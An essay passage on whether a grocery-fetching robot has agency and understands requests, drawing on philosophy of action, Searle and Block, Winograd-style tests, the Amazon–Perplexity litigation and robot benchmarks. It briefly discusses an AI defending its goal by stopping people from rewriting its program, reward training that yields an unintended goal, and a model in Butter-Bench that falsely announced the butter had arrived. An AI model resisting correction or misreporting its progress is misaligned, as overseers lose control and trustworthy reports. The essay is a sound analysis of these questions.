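Daemon also thought that a robot is an "entity" only because we regard it as one, whereas a person is an individual because they have experiences. InPitzotl replied with the example of alien hand syndrome, in which one of a person's hands makes seemingly purposeful movements that the person doesn't feel in control of. He said it can follow a stroke or surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The patient has experiences, yet the patient and the hand behave like two agents. InPitzotl concluded that a person is one agent because their goals, perceptions and movements work together. He said experience makes people aware of being one agent but doesn't make them one, just as seeing an apple doesn't create the apple.

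Daemon replied that the operation creates two experiencing entities. If so, the example doesn't separate agency from experience, because each half may have its own experiences. But the surgeon only cut connections. If that turned one individual into two, connections must help determine how many individuals there are, even if each individual must also be conscious.

Toyota's robot is modestly integrated, in that its state machine keeps the wheels from driving off while the arm is reaching into a shelf. If one server planned for ten robots and sent whichever was nearest the fruit, the fleet would seem to be a single agent with ten bodies under InPitzotl's criterion, which is odd but not absurd. It is harder to say whether the agent includes the camera rig that mapped the shop, or a product database in another city. Daemon can fairly say that we draw the agent's boundary wherever it suits us.

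### Whose goal it is

Daemon's next reason was that a cat wants something when it follows its owner around the house, while a robot can't want anything. InPitzotl didn't see what this added. He asked what his cat wants when it licks its paw, apart from trying to lick it.

Wanting something can explain why an animal does several different things. A hungry cat follows its owner, miaows, scratches at the cupboard and stops when someone feeds it, and its hunger explains why these activities go together. A robot could have a state that plays a similar role. If its battery runs low, it might leave the fruit aisle, look for a charger, try another one if the first is occupied, and then go back for the bananas. Denying that this is wanting because the robot doesn't *feel* short of power assumes that wanting requires experience.

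The robot's goals come from other people, but that alone can't disqualify them. Joe wouldn't have gone for bananas if nobody had asked him, and evolution gave the cat its hunger. Joe differs from Toyota's robot in having his own reasons for agreeing. He may like the person who asked or owe her a favour, and he could have refused, whereas the robot has nothing to weigh an order against. Engineers could make it weigh orders by giving it several standing goals that sometimes conflict, but it still wouldn't be any worse off if the bananas never arrived.

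### A thermostat with crossed wires

InPitzotl's best example of what agency involves is a faulty thermostat. Its coil of two metals bends with the temperature, and its owner has set it to keep the room between 70 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit (about 21 to 24 degrees Celsius). But its wires are crossed, so the heating comes on when the room is too hot and the cooling comes on when it is too cold. InPitzotl then imagines a person or a robot in a room with a thermometer and a switch whose labels are swapped, so that "cool" turns on the heating and "heat" turns on the cooling.

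If everything worked properly, the thermostat, the person and the robot would all control the temperature. With the faults, only the thermostat is certain to fail. The person and the robot may never work out what is wrong, but they have a fair chance of turning the switch back to neutral when the room gets hotter instead of cooler.

A simplified thermostat, which works harder the further the temperature is from its target, shows why the fault is so bad. Let *e*ₙ be the number of degrees above the target at the *n*th reading. A correctly wired device removes a fifth of the error each time, and a miswired one adds a fifth:

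correct: *e*ₙ₊₁ = 0.8*e*ₙ  
miswired: *e*ₙ₊₁ = 1.2*e*ₙ

If the room starts three degrees too warm, the error after ten readings is 3 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.3 degrees with the correct wiring and 3 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 18.6 degrees with the wrong wiring. Both devices respond to the error, but neither checks whether its response makes the error smaller or larger, so neither compares predicted and actual results, which InPitzotl requires of an agent.

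The same test explains why he didn't count a heat-seeking missile as an agent, for which he gave no reason at the time. Many missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation. The missile's sideways acceleration is

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*,

where *V* is the speed at which it is closing on the target, *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is turning, and *N* is a constant, usually between three and five. With *N* = 4, *V* = 600 metres per second and *ω* = 0.01 radians per second, the missile accelerates sideways at 24 metres per second squared. This is an impressive piece of control, but if a technician connected the fins the wrong way round, a simple missile would turn away from its target and go on doing so.

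But InPitzotl's test is easy to pass. An engineer could add a few lines of code to the miswired thermostat so that it predicts which way the temperature will move after each reading and reverses its output if the prediction is wrong. When the error rises from 3 to 3.6 degrees, the code reverses the output, and nine readings later the error is down to about 0.5 degrees. Because this thermostat predicts, compares and corrects, InPitzotl must either accept that it is trying, just a little, to control the temperature, or say that trying requires a wider range of possible actions. Either answer brings him close to Dennett's view that the thermostat and the robot differ only in degree.

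Toyota's robot might not do well on the test either. If a technician swapped the leads to its left and right wheels, the robot would detect through its cameras that it was leaving its route, but nothing in the published design suggests that it could identify the cause. People adapt to comparable changes. Someone who puts on glasses that shift everything to one side at first misses the objects they reach for, but usually adjusts within minutes.

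### Beliefs, desires and rewards

Philosophers have proposed several other tests of agency. The best known comes from Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. For example, Joe goes to the shop because he wants bananas and believes that the shop sells them. Davidson later explained how this covers things people do by mistake. If a man deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, then spilling the coffee is something he did, but not if someone jogged his elbow. By the same reasoning, a robot that picks up plantains, taking them for bananas, has done something by mistake, whereas a robot that a customer bumps into the melons has only had an accident.

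The belief and desire must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Something similar could happen to a robot if processing the order drained so much power that its arm twitched and knocked the bananas into the basket. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right way is.

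To apply Davidson's account to the robot, we need to know whether it has beliefs and desires, which is no easier to establish than whether it understands. Davidson argued that having beliefs requires the idea that one could be wrong, and that only a creature with language can have that idea. This implies that cats don't act for reasons, and neither do children who haven't learned to talk. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept that.

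Animals can meet Fred Dretske's standard. The bend in a thermostat's coil indicates the temperature, but it switches on the heating because an engineer connected it that way. The engineer used the bend because of what it indicates, so the thermostat has no reason of its own. But when a rat learns to press a lever after a light comes on, the brain state that indicates the light begins to control the pressing *because* it indicates the light. Dretske concluded that the rat acts for a reason. The trained parts of Toyota's robot come closer to meeting this standard than the hand-written parts do, as with his account of content.

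Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on artificial minds, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Such a system tries out actions, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself to score higher. If it also has a model of its surroundings and uses that model to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing, Butlin thinks it is reasonable to say that it acts for reasons. A robot would meet this standard if it had learned through such training to reach around a pile of apples because its model predicted that reaching through them would bring the pile down.

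Engineers choose the robot's rewards, but that doesn't rule out the robot having its own goals, since the cat didn't choose what tastes good to it either. Training by reward can also produce a goal the engineers didn't intend. If they reward the robot whenever the scale in its basket registers 1.2 kilograms, it may learn to pick up whatever is heaviest and nearest. It would then be pursuing weight when the engineers wanted bananas, so in that case at least its goal wouldn't be theirs.

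The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks looking for a single threshold is a mistake. He describes a system's agency by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. A missile, which plans nothing, affects the world far more than a chess program, which plans well. This is the most useful account for comparing machines. Daemon can't use it to determine how much agency understanding requires, but perhaps no theory of agency could settle that.

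### Self-made agents

Theorists who start from biology offer Daemon a better reason for denying that the robot is an agent. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three conditions:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time.
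3. **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity by norms of its own, which it can succeed or fail in meeting.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are enough. In one of their examples, the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the movements don't aim at anything. Shaking after drinking coffee fails for the same reason. A kitten being warmed by its mother meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the mother does the warming.

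The asymmetry condition is the least obvious of the three. For most of the drop, gravity and air act on a diver just as they act on someone who has fallen off the cliff, yet only the diver is doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = F_Q(*S*, *E*)  
d*E*/d*t* = G_Q(*S*, *E*)  
Δ*p* = H_T(*S*), where *p* ∈ Q

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its surroundings. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions *Q*. In the third, the agent itself changes some of those conditions during an interval *T*. The diver does this by pushing off from the edge. A robot seems to do it too when it closes its gripper on a bunch of bananas, because the fruit then moves with the arm.

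But the robot fails the other two conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together mechanically and they work by standards that a designer or observer finds useful. Similarly, a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" because someone has a use for them as a set. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end, so some things must mark themselves off. A living cell does this by constantly rebuilding itself and its membrane. It *ought* to keep doing so, whatever anyone else thinks, because it will fall apart if it stops.

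This explains what Daemon might have meant by saying that the robot's goals are ours, and why we draw the robot's boundaries to suit ourselves. But Daemon couldn't comfortably accept the theory, because Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when it swims towards food. Daemon had said in the thread that a bacterium doesn't experience the chemicals it swims towards and that chemistry fully explains what it does.

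The theory doesn't permanently exclude machines either. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that its three conditions don't mention being alive. Suppose a robot earned a fee for each delivery and spent it on electricity and spare parts, so that too many failed errands would shut it down permanently. It would then have something of its own to lose, though it still wouldn't build itself as a cell does. But it might go round the shop exactly as before and be no better at telling bananas from plantains. Having something at stake may therefore make the robot more of an agent without improving its understanding of the errand.

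The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that computer programs only mimic agency, for three reasons. First, living things make themselves and so can set their own goals, whereas people give a program its target. Second, living things have nothing like the separation between software and hardware. Third, living things face a large world of badly defined problems, whereas a program works in a small world where someone has already defined them. The third reason fits Toyota's robot well. A supermarket is a large world, but the robot deals only with the products in its database and a few things that can go wrong. The reason may not apply to every robot, since InPitzotl imagined one that copes with whatever the shop contains.

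The table applies these accounts to InPitzotl's examples. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, and the others come from applying their conditions to cases they may not have discussed.

| Account of agency | Thermostat | Heat-seeking missile | Cat following its owner | Grocery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InPitzotl: predicts, compares and corrects | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it can do the whole errand |
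| Davidson: a belief and a desire cause the act | No | No | No, for lack of language | Only if it has beliefs and desires |
| Dretske: learned states guide it because of what they indicate | No | No | Yes, where it has learned | Perhaps, in its trained parts |
| Butlin: learns from rewards | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it learned that way |
| Dung: several abilities, each in degrees | Almost none | Little, apart from its impact | A good deal | Some |
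| Barandiaran and colleagues: maintains itself and has its own norms | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jaeger: makes itself and sets its own goals | No | No | Yes | No, it only mimics an agent |

The thermostat is a fairly easy case for all the accounts, and the cat is difficult only for Davidson's. The accounts disagree about the robot because some define agency by how a thing controls what it does, and others by where its goals came from or what it has to lose. Whether the robot understands a request well enough to act on it correctly seems to depend mostly on how it controls what it does.

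### The robot that shoots at blue things

All these accounts except Davidson's refer to goals fairly freely. A thought experiment popular among people who worry about advanced AI gives a reason to be more careful. A robot scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. After watching it for an hour, most people would say that its goal is to get rid of blue things. Then someone fits a lens that inverts the colours. The robot starts shooting at yellow things, and doesn't remove the lens or look for the blue things it is missing. Its program only fires the laser when the camera registers blue. It contains no count of blue things and no preference for a world without them.

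A mechanical explanation doesn't rule out a goal, any more than it ruled out knowledge, but the lens shows that we attributed the wrong goal to the robot. If its goal were instead to stop *seeing* blue, it could succeed more easily by pointing its camera at the ceiling, but it never does that either.

It seems that a system can have a real goal without defending it, though some people conclude that it must defend it, for instance by stopping anyone who tried to fit the lens or rewrite its program. Joe wants bananas, but he will happily drop the idea if someone tells him there are plenty at home. Similarly, a grocery robot that resisted being sent for leeks instead would be harder to live with, but the resistance wouldn't make it more of an agent.

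We can learn more about a grocery robot's goal by giving it the item it is looking for. Suppose a customer puts a bunch of bananas in its basket while it is on its way to the fruit aisle. If its goal is to have bananas, it should notice them and go home. Toyota's robot doesn't detect an item that falls on the way to the basket, so it would presumably miss one that someone added and go on to pick up a second bunch. Its goal is better described as picking an item from a certain shelf than as getting bananas. A person can sometimes act just as mechanically, but would usually realize that they no longer needed to fetch the bananas.

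### Two shopping lists

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopper to explain what is special about knowing what one is doing. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. If both lists say butter and the man has bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. The detective's mistake is in his list, so he should correct it.

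A person who acts intentionally has what Anscombe called practical knowledge of what he is doing. The shopper knows he is buying butter because that is what he is setting out to do, not because he has watched his own hands, and his knowledge helps bring about the thing he knows. Anscombe thought that philosophers had tried to treat all knowledge as the detective's kind, in which the facts come first and the mind has to match them. The shopper can normally also answer the question "Why?" He is reaching into the fridge to get the butter, and he is getting the butter because it is on the list.

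She added that it makes no difference whether the shopper wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. Either way, he has to make his purchases match it. This point is probably the best answer to Daemon's remark that we have a goal for the robot, because a goal set by someone else can still guide whoever carries it out, as the list guides the shopper.

When the robot picks up plantains by mistake, it still has an order for bananas stored, and it may also have a record that the basket contains bananas. The record is like the detective's list, and it is false. The order is like the shopper's list, and the mistake is in what the robot did. We can check this by asking what the robot would do if the till identified the fruit as plantains. If the order worked like a shopper's list, the robot would correct its record and take the fruit back to the shelf. If the robot changed the order to "plantains"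 and drove home, the order would be working like the detective's list, and it would be a mistake to call it a goal.

Engineers sometimes train robots with a method called hindsight experience replay. After a failed attempt, the software treats whatever the robot achieved as its goal, so that the robot can learn from the attempt as if it had succeeded. Changing the goal this way is useful in training, but a robot fetching groceries has to bring back what was on the original list.

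Toyota's robot does neither of these things, because it has no till to alert it to a mistake. Its order still comes before the pick and directs it, unlike the detective's list, which only records what the shopper picks. But if the robot's category has only ever amounted to "long yellow thing that comes away in the gripper", the plantains match its own list, and it has failed only by its owner's.

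The robot also has a weak form of practical knowledge. It can tell that it is heading for the fruit aisle without observing its own movement, because the aisle is the next stop on the route that directs it. It is much less able to answer the question "Why?" Its program could trace the grasp back to the order, but no further. Adding a language model wouldn't necessarily help. If the model looked at the camera images and the motor record and then wrote "I'm reaching for the bananas because you asked for them", it would be describing the robot as the detective describes the shopper. The sentence would express practical knowledge only if whatever produced it was also guiding the arm.

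### Responsibility and the law

Daemon's last reason for denying that the robot is an agent was that if it ran amok in the supermarket and tore somebody's head off, the robot wouldn't be the one to go to jail. InPitzotl pointed out that a tiger wouldn't go to jail either. We would blame whoever let it in, yet the tiger would hardly be acting involuntarily. He seems clearly right that something can be an agent without being to blame for what it does. Small children also do things on purpose for which we don't hold them fully responsible.

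A court can decide who has bought something without deciding whether the software has a mind. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes it as a tool of the person who uses it. The commentary also says that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts might then have to reconsider that description.

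American courts are now considering software that shops. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, then sued. District judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred it, finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On appeal, according to Stockopedia, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

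The appeals court didn't need to answer him. It lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 because the federal anti-hacking statute concerns access by a person and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that much depended on which computers contacted Amazon. The user's browser does. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but on the facts before the court they never contacted Amazon directly, so the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help.

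This sounds like Daemon's view that we use computers to do things, but it gives Daemon little support. The definition of a person that the court cited includes corporations, which feel nothing, and excludes tigers. The court also said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and confirmed that it had blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, from its site. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. By 1 December, a federal judge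 had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

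## What the robot's behaviour can show

We cannot observe another person's understanding directly, so we judge whether someone understood a request for bananas from what they say and do. Some of Searle's critics argue that we should judge machines the same way. According to this "other minds" reply to his Chinese Room argument, a machine that behaves as well as a person gives us equally good evidence that it understands.

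Searle answered in 1980 that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He thought he couldn't be attributing a program and its output, since those could exist without the mental state. He added that scientists who study the mind take minds for granted, just as physicists take physical objects for granted.

That answers the claim that understanding is nothing but correct behaviour. But in the other minds reply, as in Cappelen and Dever's argument, behaviour is only evidence of understanding, so Searle still has to explain why evidence that is good enough for Joe isn't good enough for a robot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, taking human minds for granted wouldn't help us with visitors from another planet. If they learned English and brought bananas when we asked for them, we would credit them with understanding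 without first examining their brains.

Searle also accepted that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved exactly like a person, until we learned that a computer was running it. Daemon argued similarly on the forum that it would be ridiculous to believe that you are the only person who understands anything, but that we know a robot doesn't understand, "because we programmed the bloody robot".

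A good argument for this remark is that our evidence about other people goes beyond their behaviour. We also know that they have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. We would lack this extra evidence for a robot that behaved exactly like Joe. How much that matters depends on whether understanding requires anything like a human brain, which is part of what Daemon and InPitzotl were arguing about. Knowing the mechanism can also mislead us. Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens discover that our heads are full of meat and can't believe that we think.

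### A machine with every answer written down

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would do well in an hour-long Turing test, yet Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had thought of every clever thing it said. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it.

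A robot built this way would store a movement for every possible series of camera images. A single image with 921,600 colour values, each at one of 256 levels, can take 256⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ forms. That number has about 2.2 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Most of these images would be meaningless noise, but even a tiny fraction of the rest would be too many to store.

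Block's machine therefore refutes a definition of intelligence, but behaviour can still be useful evidence. If a robot copes with whatever happens in a busy shop, we can be confident that it isn't looking up each movement in a complete table. But a much smaller table may be enough to pass a limited test. If an examiner always asks the same hundred questions, a machine that stores the hundred answers will get full marks.

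Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, passed a test of this kind. He tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when he noticed slight movements that his questioners didn't know they were making. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions. Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner didn't know it or when he couldn't see the questioner. Engineers now run similar checks on robots, called perturbation tests, in which they change the scene or the instruction to see whether the robot's success depends on the right features.

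### Knowing without passing

Hans performed well without being competent at arithmetic. A person or machine can also be competent and perform badly, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone complained in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines tend to forget this. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, he pointed out that psychologists who study infants are careful to distinguish what a child can do from what the child happens to do in one experiment. An infant may fail a task because of a weak grip or a short memory. Firestone asked for the same care with machines. Researchers can put people under the machine's limits, put the machine under human limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

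Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people pictures to which image-recognition programs had given absurd labels, and asked them to guess the machine's label from a choice of labels. People did much better than chance. Such labels make machine vision look completely unlike ours, but part of the apparent difference came from asking the people and the machines different questions.

In the forum thread, Daemon offered the sentences about councillors and protestors as something no computer could understand. A member called I like sushi read "they" as the councillors in both sentences, citing a supposed rule that an unclear pronoun refers to the subject. The member added that people whose councillors had favoured violence for generations would read the sentences differently. Daemon replied, "You have misunderstood the sentences!" By Daemon's test, the member had done no better than a computer.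 But the member plainly knew what councillors and protestors are, and made the mistake by applying a bad rule, not because of a lack of experience of the world.

### The tests that Daemon set for computers

Daemon's sentences are nearly the same as a pair the computer scientist Terry Winograd used in 1972. Hector Levesque later made Winograd's pair the model for a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item in the test has two versions that differ in a word or phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. A machine that guesses gets about half of the answers right.

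In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on *WinoGrande*, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and it then got 90.1% right on Levesque's test. So a program could already do this two years before Daemon said that computers couldn't. On the WinoGrande problems, people scored 94%, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. By then Vid Kocijan and colleagues had written a history of Levesque's test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

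Daemon's second test was to translate the sentence "If the baby fails to thrive on raw milk, boil it." Google Translate ended its Dutch version with "kook hem dan", which Daemon translated back as "boil him". Daemon took this as proof that the program lacked understanding because it wasn't involved with the world. The example is less conclusive than that, because the Dutch words for "baby" and "milk" both take the article "de", so "hem" could grammatically refer to the milk, even if most readers would think of the baby first. The English sentence is ambiguous in the same way. A translator who understands it can avoid the ambiguity by repeating the word "milk", and so can a current chatbot.

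Daemon's third test was conversational implicature, in which a speaker conveys something without saying it. Someone who is asked whether the Ethiopians won any gold medals and replies that they won some silver ones implies that they won no gold. Someone who is offered cake and replies "I'm on a diet" is declining it. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested language models on 600 exchanges like these, asking, for instance, whether "I wore gloves" means yes or no when someone is asked if they left fingerprints. People got about 86% right. Many models did little better than chance, but GPT-4 roughly matched people when prompted to reason step by step. Language models have improved a lot since then, so none of Daemon's tests now separates computers from people.

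One response is that these tests never measured understanding. The example about the councillors has appeared in so many articles about artificial intelligence that a model may have seen the answer many times in its training text. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Levesque's former allies, didn't conclude that the machines had acquired common sense. InPitzotl, who was defending the robot, had already said in 2021 that passing would prove less than it seemed to. Even if programmers solved implicature, he said, Daemon's translation software still wouldn't know what a banana is.

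The other response is that the machines have gained some understanding. Chatbots can also handle new sentences of the same kind. A listener has to use the fact that dogs steal meat to work out what "The dog looks happy" implies about the roast beef. A system that uses such facts correctly in unfamiliar conversations has acquired part of the understanding that the test was about.

Daemon can't simply take the first view, having treated the machines' failures as evidence. Let *U* be the claim that a machine understands. The probability of *U* before a test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure:

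P(*U*) = P(*U* | pass) × P(pass) + P(*U* | fail) × P(fail)

If a failure would lower the probability of *U*, a pass must raise it, because the probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Daemon could avoid this conclusion by giving *U* a probability of zero from the start, but then Google's mistake wasn't evidence against *U* either.

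Passing a test may only slightly raise the probability that a machine understands, if a machine without understanding would also have had a good chance of passing. We can fairly conclude that chatbots have become good at working out what a speaker probably means, which is part of understanding a request well enough to act correctly on it. But to find out whether the word "bananas" would lead a robot to actual fruit, we have to test the robot with real objects.

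### Salad dressing, soup and nonsense

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for comparing vision-language-action models. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket, which is a small part of the grocery errand. Many models succeed at LIBERO's tasks more than 90% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the models are tested on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. A model could therefore score highly by memorising its movements.

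Zhou and colleagues tested the arm by changing its tasks. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm still fetched the dressing. It could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when instructed to do one and then the other.

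Three models, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, made 50 attempts at each task. Moving the objects or slightly altering the task reduced their success nearly to zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. In one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 failed every time.

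Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised movements and layouts instead of understanding the tasks. The grasp at empty air is hard to explain any other way. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence. If a customer who buys salad dressing every morning mumbled something, a shop assistant might also reach for the salad dressing. The assistant could ask what the customer meant, though, whereas these models can only output movements.

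The paper is also inconsistent about rewording. Its introduction says that even a small change of wording badly affected the models, but its results section says they appeared stable when the wording changed, and attributes this to overfitting. Overfitting could explain the stability if the models had learned to ignore their instructions, since rewording would then have no effect.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more closely, using ten models and seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four models under some of these changes.

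| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new position | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

The camera results may not show much about understanding. Glasses that shift everything to one side also make people miss what they reach for, even though they still understand the request. People do adapt to the glasses, however, whereas these models don't learn during the test.

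Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might be good at language, they might pick out a few keywords, or they might hardly use the instruction at all. To decide between these, they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On one group of tasks it did about as well as before, and it became much worse only on the longest tasks. Then, in a scene that contained both alphabet soup and tomato sauce, they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup.

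This result is the strongest evidence against the view that these models understood their instructions. Unlike the nonsense string, "pick up the tomato sauce" has a clear meaning, and the sauce was there to pick up. The models did use their camera images, since they almost never succeeded with every camera blacked out, and extra objects hardly distracted several of them. But in these tests they mostly didn't use the instruction to choose between the objects in view.

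### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Later models have closed much of the gap in average scores between altered and unaltered trials. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a system that succeeds in 87.8% of the altered LIBERO-Plus trials and 98.2% of the unaltered ones. The system succeeds in 96.2% of trials in which the arm starts in a new position, compared with 6.6% for π0. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is 2.1 points behind the system overall. According to *ΔWAM*, the method alone doesn't solve the problem of moved cameras or large rearrangements of the scene.

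The system's developers trained it further on the benchmark's official demonstrations. If those demonstrations already included altered scenes, part of the improvement comes from practice on the kinds of changes the benchmark tests. Such training can make a robot more useful, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the robot could cope with a change it had never been shown.

ΔWAM also scores 91.2% when the instruction is reworded, the best result in its comparison. This doesn't show that it uses the words, because OpenVLA-OFT scored 81.5% on the same kind of test even though it could complete some tasks without an instruction. To show that the gap has closed, developers would have to ask for the tomato sauce again and report what the arm picked up.

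*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares each model's score under changed conditions with its score when nothing has changed, using the same test software throughout. This kind of comparison is necessary because a model that starts with a high score can lose many points and still have a respectable score. In the 2025 figures, OpenVLA-OFT starts almost 12 points ahead of π0-fast, but moving the camera lowers its score by 37.4 points and π0-fast's by only 19.1.

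### Passing the butter

The LIBERO tests evaluate models that move an arm. Many household robots also have a language model that decides what to do next. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested the language model separately in *Butter-Bench*. They used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so a failed grip couldn't be mistaken for a bad decision. The language model could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send a message.

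The job was to bring somebody butter. The team divided it into five tasks, added a sixth that combined them, and ran each task five times per model. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand. This setup is close to the equal footing Firestone recommends.

People completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. A version of Gemini that Google had specially trained for reasoning about physical space completed only 27%.

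The models did worst on a task in which the person who wanted the butter had left the place marked on the map. The robot had to notice that nobody was there and ask where the person had gone. The human operators always did this, and the models never did. In another task, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. The human operators succeeded 67% of the time and the models 10%. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later.

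Five attempts are too few to say much about one model. A model that noticed an absent person 30% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of failing all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The 30 failures across all six models are stronger evidence. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

Some of the test scores were also misleading, either too low or too high. One task was to find the bag that probably contained butter. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the correct one, a paper bag with a sticker about keeping food chilled, as a likely candidate and turned the robot to get a better look. It turned too far, lost track of where it was and gave up, which counted as a failure. On another task, planning a long route in short stages, the same model scored 60%. Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models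 kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, regardless of the walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner.

Similarly, the models would send the robot down stairs until the team told them it had wheels, and then they began to avoid stairs. They could use the fact once they had it, so they understood something about wheels and stairs, but they hadn't worked out what kind of body they were controlling.

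The 40% shows what language models could do with this robot in 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so it is not necessarily a limit.

### Five changes to the errand

These experiments suggest how to test InPitzotl's robot. We would first check that it can fetch bananas from its usual shop, and then change one thing at a time. The table compares a robot that has memorised a routine for the usual shop with one that represents the goal of getting bananas for the person who asked.

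| Change | Memorised routine | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|
| The staff have moved the bananas to another aisle | Reaches for the old place, and grasps nothing or the wrong fruit | Looks elsewhere in the shop, or asks the staff |
| The bananas have sold out | Grasps air, or brings whatever is on the stand | Tries another shop, or comes back and says there were none |
| A plastic bunch is on display in front of the real ones | Brings the plastic bunch | Notices that it is too light or too hard, and takes a real bunch |
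| The request is garbled: "Please get some fdsgfd" | Fetches bananas as usual | Asks what the person wants |
| The request is negated: "Don't get bananas, we have plenty" | Fetches bananas as usual | Stays at home |

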